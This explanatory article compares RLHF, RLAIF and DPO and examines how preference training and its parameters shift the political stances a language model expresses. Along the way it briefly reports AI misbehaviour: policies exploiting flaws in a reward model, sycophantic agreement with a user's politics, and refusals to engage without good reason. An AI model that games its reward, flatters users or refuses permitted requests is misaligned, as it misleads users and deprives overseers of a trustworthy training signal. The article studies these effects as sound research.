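# DPO, RLAIF and RLHF compared: how preference training shapes a language model's values and opinions

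## Two separate choices: who judges and how the model is trained

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. It is part of post-training, which turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). All three can change the opinions a model expresses, because "better" can mean "more agreeable to whoever is judging".

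A value is a general standard of what matters, such as liberty or equality, and it bears on many questions. An opinion is a position on one contested question, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. A stance is what a reader finds in a single answer: support for a proposal, opposition to it or neutrality. In a language model, only stances can be observed directly. Suppose a model supports higher immigration in 70 answers out of 100, stays neutral in 20 and opposes it in 10. As far as a count of answers can show, that spread is the model's opinion on immigration. A tendency that runs through many such questions is evidence of its values. These terms can be used without settling whether the model believes anything.

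### From predicting text to comparing answers

A base model has had only the first kind of training. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and it writes whole paragraphs by repeating this step. A base model asked whether immigration should rise may answer, add nine more survey questions, or start a newspaper column, because all of these follow such questions in its training data. People with all kinds of views wrote that data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds: a model should be able to recognize it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. Post-training therefore has to select from what the base model can already produce. The right selection is fairly obvious for a factual misconception but not for immigration,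 where it will reflect somebody's preference, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models, using about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. The model also imitates any stance in the example answers, so SFT can carry opinions too. The drawbacks of SFT are mostly practical. Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to pin down in one correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an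 ideal one.

A preference pair records such a comparison. It consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, the prompt might be "Should our country admit more immigrants?" In one pair, the chosen answer is "Yes. Employers cannot fill their vacancies, and the quota should go up", and the rejected answer is "No. Housing is already short, and the quota should come down". These answers differ in stance. Another pair has the same chosen answer, but its rejected answer makes the identical case in five paragraphs with a bulleted list, so the two differ only in style.

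Training on the pair about quotas makes support for immigration more likely, while training on the pair about length rewards brevity and appears unrelated to immigration. But real pairs rarely differ in only one way, and a preference pair doesn't record why an answer was chosen. If raters pick the more polished answer, and the polished answers in a dataset happen to favor one side, the model can learn to favor that side too.

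### Who compares the answers

Originally, the judges were people, called raters, who read the answers and chose between them. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT based on a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

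The best-known public collection of raters' choices is HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"), from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness part, about 118,000 comparisons, the workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness part, about 44,000 comparisons, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply, so training treats the other reply as the better one.

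The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Most of the data came from US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, and at one point roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of it. When the researchers later judged a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The dataset therefore doesn't represent American opinion, or even a consistent standard of helpfulness.

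The alternative is an AI judge, a model that compares or scores answers in place of a human rater. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the standard public example. It gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, about 256,000 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 received all four answers to a prompt at once, used written descriptions of what each score meant, and had to explain its scores.

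None of those four criteria is political. Still, Cui and colleagues remark that preference data, at sufficient scale, "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators", and here the annotator is GPT-4. People are still involved when the judge is an AI, since somebody picks the judge and writes its instructions. Sometimes the instructions include a constitution, a written set of principles for the judge to apply.

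### How the comparisons change the model

Whoever did the judging, the developer now has preference pairs and a model that has been through SFT. The developer usually makes two copies of that model. One is the policy, the copy being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning and here means a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The other copy is the reference model, which stays frozen. Training discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, with a strength set by a number called β (beta). In the standard formulas, a larger β keeps the policy closer.

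The older method first trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs to score any answer. The policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically PPO (proximal policy optimisation), makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, raters compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored answers to those prompts by extrapolating from the raters' earlier choices.

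DPO trains on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It uses no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new answers. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert describes it as collapsing the reward model and the reinforcement learning into one step.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) set out the modern form of RLHF, for simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to language models. RLAIF dates from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), in which a model compared answers according to written principles. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in May 2023.

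### Four combinations

RLAIF differs from RLHF in who judges the model's responses, while DPO differs from RLHF in how those judgements are used to train the model. These choices are separate, and developers have tried every combination. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) combined DPO with AI judgements, training a small chat model on GPT-4's scores with no human labels.

| | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Directly on the pairs (DPO) |
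|---|---|---|
| **Human raters** | InstructGPT: 40 contractors supplied the example answers and rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues trained with PPO | Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF: Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO to the crowdworkers' choices |
| **AI judge** | Constitutional AI: Bai and colleagues used a model's choices for harmlessness and raters' choices for helpfulness | Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback: Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO to pairs built from GPT-4's scores |

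The Constitutional AI cell mixes the two kinds of judge, because its reward model learned from both AI and human labels. Both DPO experiments required some preparation. Rafailov and colleagues had no model fine-tuned for the HH-RLHF dialogues, so they made their reference model by first training Pythia to imitate the chosen answers. Tunstall and colleagues turned GPT-4's scores into pairs by marking the answer with the highest average score as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. They thought that always rejecting the worst answer would make the contrast too easy and the pairs less varied.

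Researchers have changed each choice while keeping the other fixed, which is the best evidence that the two are separable. Anthropic used the HH-RLHF dataset for reinforcement learning before Rafailov and colleagues used it for DPO. Similarly, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and ran PPO, while Tunstall and colleagues used the same dataset for DPO. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) changed the judge instead in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had Google's PaLM 2 rejudge the pairs of answers in existing datasets of human choices, then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used the same reinforcement learning with both.

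DPO is a way to train the model, while the AI feedback in RLAIF is a choice of judge, so the two can be combined. Zephyr, for example, was trained with DPO on an AI judge's preferences. The two choices get confused partly because many authors use "RLHF" for all preference training, including DPO on labels that no human produced. Comparisons need the narrower sense: human raters, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

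This matters for questions about opinions. Suppose Zephyr turned out to lean further left than InstructGPT. The two models differ in judge, training method, base model, prompts and SFT data, so that comparison alone couldn't show which of these was responsible. An informative experiment compares models within one row or one column of the table and holds everything else fixed.

The table leaves out some variants. Lee and colleagues also tested RLAIF without a reward model, where the AI judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They call this "direct" RLAIF, but unlike DPO it still uses reinforcement learning. There are also online forms of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers for a judge to score.

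### What developers do now

Current open recipes use several of these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, the reward comes mainly from checking the answer, for example whether a mathematical result is correct or a program passes its tests. Such checks don't favor any opinion on a topic like immigration, but this stage also included general chat, where there is often nothing to check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the conversational version of the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples and about 260,000 preference pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model.

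The order of the stages isn't settled. The first release of Apertus, a Swiss public project, used SFT followed by a single alignment stage that drew on existing reward models and a written charter of values (*Apertus*, 2025). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts reinforcement learning on checkable answers before DPO, and adds a final stage based on the charter for the smaller of its two models.

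AI judges provide much of the feedback in that recipe. According to *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), the larger Apertus model first trains on pairs of replies from 24 models, scored by the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, and then on pairs of its own replies. In the charter stage for the smaller model, another Qwen model reads each reply alongside the charter and gives feedback, which is used for training without any preference pairs. The charter is a Swiss statement of values, so the smaller model learns those values through a Chinese model's reading of them. The label "DPO" leaves out this kind of detail, though only testing can show whether it affects the answers.

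We know these details only because these projects published them. Xu and colleagues observe that the most capable models can be used only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest models with downloadable weights typically come without the data, code, recipes and values behind them. Bai and colleagues note in *Constitutional AI* that raters' choices often stay private too, and that publishing tens of thousands of labels explains little by itself because nobody can take in their combined effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 through post-training using the copies of each model that the developers released after every stage. With a closed model, an outsider can measure the finished model's opinions but can't tell which stage produced them.

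## How a model's opinions are measured

To show that training changed a model's opinions, a researcher has to run the same test on two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The prompts, sampling settings and scoring must stay the same, and the results must differ more between the checkpoints than between two runs on one checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint must also have answered the questions, because otherwise training may only have taught the model to answer them. Attributing the change to one cause, such as DPO, requires a comparison model that differs only in that factor.

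Most published tests examine a finished model only once, so they can show that it leans left but not when it started to.

### Questionnaires, polls and probabilities

The simplest test is a questionnaire written for people. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how far they agree with a series of statements, and their answers place them on an economic axis and a social one. Voting advice applications help voters choose a party before an election by comparing their agreement or disagreement with policy statements to the parties' own answers. A researcher can give either questionnaire to a model by pasting in each statement and allowing only the listed answers. These forced-choice tests take little effort to run and are easy to score.

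Some tests compare a model's opinions with people's. OpinionQA, described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, does this using public opinion polls. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) places 43 models on the same scale as American politicians, judges and voters. For this study, the models voted on 1,221 bills from Congress, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answered 46 questions from a large election survey. Many models looked moderate overall, but only because strong positions cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. If training pushed a model left on abortion and right on taxes, its overall score might not change, so a test for changed opinions needs to report each topic separately.

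A forced choice gives a finer measurement when the researcher can read the model's next-token probabilities. If the model has to answer A or B, the log-odds of A are log P(A) − log P(B), so 0 means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1 in favor of A, and +3 means about 20 to 1. If training raises the probability of A from 60% to 90%, A is the more likely answer before and after, but its log-odds rise from about 0.4 to 2.2.

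*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) uses log-odds to test which countries a model favors. Its 79 scenarios each describe a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and ask which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results, because models often prefer whichever option comes first. They also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model with a real preference should then give the opposite answer, and only 31 scenarios passed this check reliably enough for the main analysis.

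### Open answers and the stance distribution

Most people ask a chatbot questions and read its written answers rather than give it a questionnaire, so researchers also let models answer freely and then classify the stance of each answer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this method to measure how models' stances change during training. They took questions from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, 550 in all.

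For each question, the model writes five answers at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that allows some randomness. GPT-4o then reads each answer and assigns probabilities to three labels: support, neutral and oppose. The labels refer to the topic, not to the wording of the question. A "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" therefore counts as opposing immigration. Averaging these probabilities gives the model's stance distribution on the topic:

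v(T, s) = the average of p(s | x, y, T) over prompts x about topic T and sampled answers y

Here s is one of the three stances, and p(s | x, y, T) is the probability that answer y to prompt x takes that stance on T. The drift magnitude is the difference between two checkpoints:

M(T, s) = v(T, s) at the later checkpoint − v(T, s) at the earlier one

The three stance probabilities always add up to 1, so the three drifts add up to 0. When support increases, it matters whether it replaces neutral answers or opposing ones. Bhatia and colleagues also define drift time, the fraction of the training steps that pass before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest level. A drift time of 0.1 means the change was essentially complete a tenth of the way through training. They used both measures to compare SFT with several kinds of preference training.

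This method depends on the classifier's accuracy. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. That is good, but if the errors mostly went in one direction, they could look like a small drift in the model's opinions whenever training changed the style of its answers.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined several instruments instead of relying on one. He gave each model three political questionnaires ten times each. He also had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and measured this text in three ways:

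- whether it used more of the two-word phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants"
- whether GPT-4o-mini classified the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
- whether the text was more positive about left-wing or right-wing figures, out of a list of 290

The ordinary chat models leaned left on all four measures. To check the phrase method, Rozado applied it to a million news articles, and the results correlated strongly (0.80) with an independent rating of each outlet's politics. He acknowledges that the method could be flawed if the Democratic phrases are simply more common in everyday English. His combined index averages the four measures after standardizing each across the models, so it is better for ranking models than for measuring how far any of them is from neutral.

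### How two tests can disagree

Suppose a developer tests a model's opinion on immigration before and after preference training, using both open questions and a forced choice. These numbers are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers: support | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| Open answers: neutral | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Open answers: oppose | 20% | 5% | −15 points |
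| Forced choice: support | 60% | 75% | +15 points |

The forced-choice figures assume that a model given no neutral option picks sides in the same proportion as in its open answers. That proportion is 30 to 20 (60% support) before training and 15 to 5 (75%) afterwards, so the log-odds of support rise from 0.4 to 1.1.

The questionnaire alone would show a clear move to the left, while the open answers alone would show a move to neutral, with support still 10 points ahead of opposition. Both results would be correct, because the model takes a side less often than before but is more likely to choose the pro-immigration side when it does. Real models needn't follow the proportional rule, so the two tests can diverge by more than this.

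### Forcing the model to choose

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a study by Convovo, a research and design studio. The researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

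OpenAI objected that the study used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton field audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, partly supports that objection. It had 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days of the campaign. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The product and the questions both differed from Convovo's, so the instruction not to hedge may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 97% figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would have read.

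People sometimes want a model to choose. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found requests about whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for better-known contests. A forced choice shows which option a model picks when a user insists on an answer, and open answers show how it responds otherwise.

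Open-ended tests can also find large differences between models. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The 77 writing tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and the researchers compared the texts' stances with those of Swedish parties. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's stood out on migration, crime and gender.

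### Wording and sampling

The measured opinion also depends on who seems to be asking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy dilemmas. Some prompts also included the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the user's opinion, or both. Three AI judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Both kinds of information shifted the answers, and a model that was sensitive to one wasn't necessarily sensitive to the other. So if training makes a model more likely to agree with users, this could show up as a change of opinion in a test with prompts that reveal the user's politics.

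The same experiment shows that shifts in a model's opinions are harder to measure than its baseline leanings. The judges ranked the models on these leanings almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less about the shift caused by a user's identity and opinion together, where correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.76.

In everyday use, the effect of personal context seems to be smaller. The Algorithms+Elections Project had each participant ask the questions both with and without ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. In the project's preliminary analysis, memory moved the answers towards the participant's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

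A model's answers can also vary randomly between runs. With 100 independent answers, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so a small drift could easily be noise. Aldahoul and colleagues avoided most of this by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely token every time, and the answers were very consistent. But this hides how strong a preference is, because a model that would otherwise choose "yes" 55% of the time and one that would choose it 99% of the time both answer "yes" on every run.

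### Base models that don't answer the question

The most obvious way to measure the effect of post-training is to compare a chat model with its base model. But a base model may continue a question without answering it. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question to encourage an answer. This helps, but the base and chat models then get different prompts.

Rozado found that base models scored near the political center on the questionnaires but leaned slightly left on his other three measures, though less than chat models. He suggests that base models often answer incoherently, and that this noise obscures whatever leaning they have. Random answers to a questionnaire average out near the middle, so a model that gives them can look moderate whatever its leaning.

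Researchers can use next-token probabilities to check whether a model is answering the question. Bladon and Bent measure this with compliance, defined as P(A) + P(B), the total probability that the next token is one of the permitted answers. Compliance was at least 0.99 for six of their seven base models, but only 0.0004 for the base version of Mistral 7B. The log-odds for that model compare two tiny probabilities, because nearly all of the probability is on other tokens.

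Chat models can fail the check too. In English, the chat version of Mistral put only 9% of its probability on A or B, compared with 60% in French. Its score for favoring France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, but some of this large difference may come from the model answering the question in French and mostly not answering it in English.

Even when compliance is high, a score of zero doesn't prove that a model has no preference. A base model that picks option A whatever the question has perfect compliance, but it scores exactly zero because the two results cancel out when the researcher swaps the countries and averages. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have preferences that the test doesn't bring out. Their partial answer is that the same questions revealed a strong preference in the chat version of one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so the test can work on that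 family.

A model published as a "base" model may also have been trained on instruction data. Bladon and Bent suspect this of GLM 4, one of the seven, because it behaved so differently from the rest. They left it out of their claim that base models are close to neutral.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

AI companies' own tests mostly measure whether a model treats political questions fairly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason to engage.

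OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Charged prompts produced the most bias, and charged liberal prompts produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

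The journalist Benj Edwards objects in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025) that OpenAI never defines bias and instead targets a set of behaviors. In practice, the five faults serve as OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated in October, still refers to this evaluation but gives no new scores.

Anthropic tests whether a model helps both sides equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests for a persuasive essay on each side of a dispute. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sees both answers and decides whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. As Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The score is the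 percentage of pairs that pass:

| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors' models, which could raise suspicions of bias, so it repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But because most pairs are even-handed, graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was a moderate 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

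Newer Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, without the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's app. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site found no details of the grader or the number of pairs behind that figure.

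Neither company's headline score measures which way a model leans. A bias score of 0.1 could come from left-wing or right-wing answers, and a model that writes equally good essays for both sides could do well on Anthropic's test while usually taking the same side when it gives its own opinion. We therefore can't infer from a better score whether the distribution of the model's stances moved, or in which direction.

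Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it implies a neutral point from which to measure, and nobody has defined one. Other researchers rely on the public's judgment. Andrew Hall and two coauthors measure how slanted users think an answer is, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once.

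## RLHF: from raters' choices through a reward model

RLHF first trains a reward model on raters' choices, then optimizes the policy against it. The formulas for both steps are simple enough to work by hand, and they show how a model can come to give one answer almost every time when only a modest majority of raters preferred it.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyze paired comparisons. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), the reward. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

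P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability, so the reward difference is the log-odds of a rater choosing A. A difference of 1 means a split of 73% to 27%. Suppose 100 raters see two equally well-written answers about immigration, and 60 choose the one that supports more immigration while 40 choose the one that opposes it. The reward difference that matches their choices is log(60/40), or 0.405.

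Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so only the differences between those rewards matter. A reward of 3.2, for example, is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

To build the reward model for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took their SFT model, removed the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. Training adjusts this network to minimize the following loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

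loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the immigration example, 60 pairs widen support's lead in reward and 40 narrow it. The average loss is 0.693 if the rewards are equal and 0.927 if support leads by 2, because the 40 dissenting choices then count as large errors. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when support leads by 0.405. An ideal reward model therefore records the 60/40 split accurately, and the minority's choices are still represented at this stage.

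### From scores to answers

If the policy only maximized reward in the next step, it would always give the top-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if raters split 51/49, the model would then give the majority's answer every time.

RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, an approach that Ziegler and colleagues used in their early work on language models. The policy π maximizes:

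average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers the policy generates. It equals zero when the policy and the reference model are identical. The penalty exists mainly because reward models make mistakes. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from the SFT model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

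This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy π doesn't affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out and leaves a simple rule:

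log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β

In words, training takes the log-odds of the reference model and adds the reward difference divided by β. With raters split 60/40, this multiplies the odds of the supporting answer by 1.5 if β is 1, and by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, if β is 0.1. The table gives the resulting share of supporting answers when the model chooses between these two answers:

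| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |

If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 1 reproduces the raters' split, while β = 0.1 reduces the answer preferred by 40% of raters to 2% of the model's answers. The other rows show the influence of the reference model. A model that starts at 10% support for immigration still gives mostly opposing answers at β = 1, even though most raters preferred the supporting answer.

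Developers have practical reasons to choose a small β. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports experiments with DPO, which aims at the same optimum as RLHF. For two families of 7-billion-parameter models, lowering β generally improved scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, until β became too small. A developer who tunes β for quality may therefore unintentionally amplify majority preferences.

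Values of β can't be compared across projects without knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but other developers may not. The formula also describes the policy that would maximize the objective, which a real PPO run only approximates and may stop before reaching.

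A stance also covers many possible answers with different rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the outcome then depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the answers on each side, which can depend heavily on a few very high scores. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value in the paper means a weaker hold.)

For example, suppose every supporting answer has a reward of 0. Of the opposing answers, 90% have a reward of −0.5, and the other 10%, which happen to be unusually well organized, have a reward of 1. Opposing answers have a lower average reward. At β = 1 their share falls from 50% to 45%, but at β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%, because the model then gives almost only the well-organized answers. The same reward model can thus move a model's stance in either direction depending on β, and the cause may be a trait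 unrelated to politics, such as how well organized an answer is.

### What happens to raters in the minority

A 60/40 split can arise in two ways. Each rater might be torn and choose the supporting answer 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose it while the other 40% never would. The reward model gets the same data in both cases, because the training pairs don't identify the rater.

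In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, assuming all pairs are equally likely to come up.

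Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of raters prefer an answer without this information, the answer that includes it gets a reward 1.39 lower. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would then, at β = 0.1, include the information about once in a million answers. Yet if the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and annoys a high-income student by 1 point, including it is better by 1.2 points on average.

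Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method can always recover the answers' average value to raters from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't conclude that strong preferences should always get more weight, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count can also favor an answer that few raters like best. Suppose 40% of raters want the model to support immigration, 40% want it to oppose immigration, and both groups rank a neutral answer second. The other 20% rank the neutral answer first and split evenly on the other two. The neutral answer then beats each of the others by 60 to 40. If the reference model gives all three equally often, training raises the neutral answer's share from 33% to 43% at β = 1 and to 97% at β = 0.1. So a model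 could almost always stay neutral even though 80% of its raters wanted it to take a side.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this voting rule can reward dishonesty. A rater who wants answer A to beat its close rival B can lower B's score by choosing a weak third answer over B. A rater with a political agenda could use this to gain more influence than an honest rater.

According to Xiao and colleagues, when raters are split, reinforcement learning with a small β can almost eliminate the minority's preference, even if the reward model is perfect. They call this preference collapse. In their calculation for β = 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer ends up with over 99% of the probability.

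A lopsided reference model can cause collapse at any β, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B write pairs of answers, and found that one answer was often vastly more probable than the other. They suspect this is partly due to length, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. The finding is therefore weak evidence about opinions. How often a model takes a stance depends on the combined probability of all the answers that express it, so a model can support and oppose immigration equally often even if a long answer and a short one have very different probabilities.

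### Proposed remedies for lost minorities

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with log π(y|x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across answers. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(x, y)) and does not depend on the reference model. It reproduces the reward model's preferences, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40.

In its pure form, this method produced gibberish on OPT-1.3B because it also spread probability over meaningless text. The researchers then applied the new penalty only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model. They trained on HH-RLHF with PPO, and the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Surprisingly, the models' answers also tended to become less diverse by the usual measure, entropy. The researchers didn't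 test political stances.

It isn't obvious that a model should match its raters this way, on either misconceptions or opinions. On immigration, a model that did so would tell some users that the country should admit more people and others that it shouldn't, purely by chance. Matching does prevent a 60% preference among raters from becoming 98% of the model's answers, but someone still has to decide whether the raters' split is the right target.

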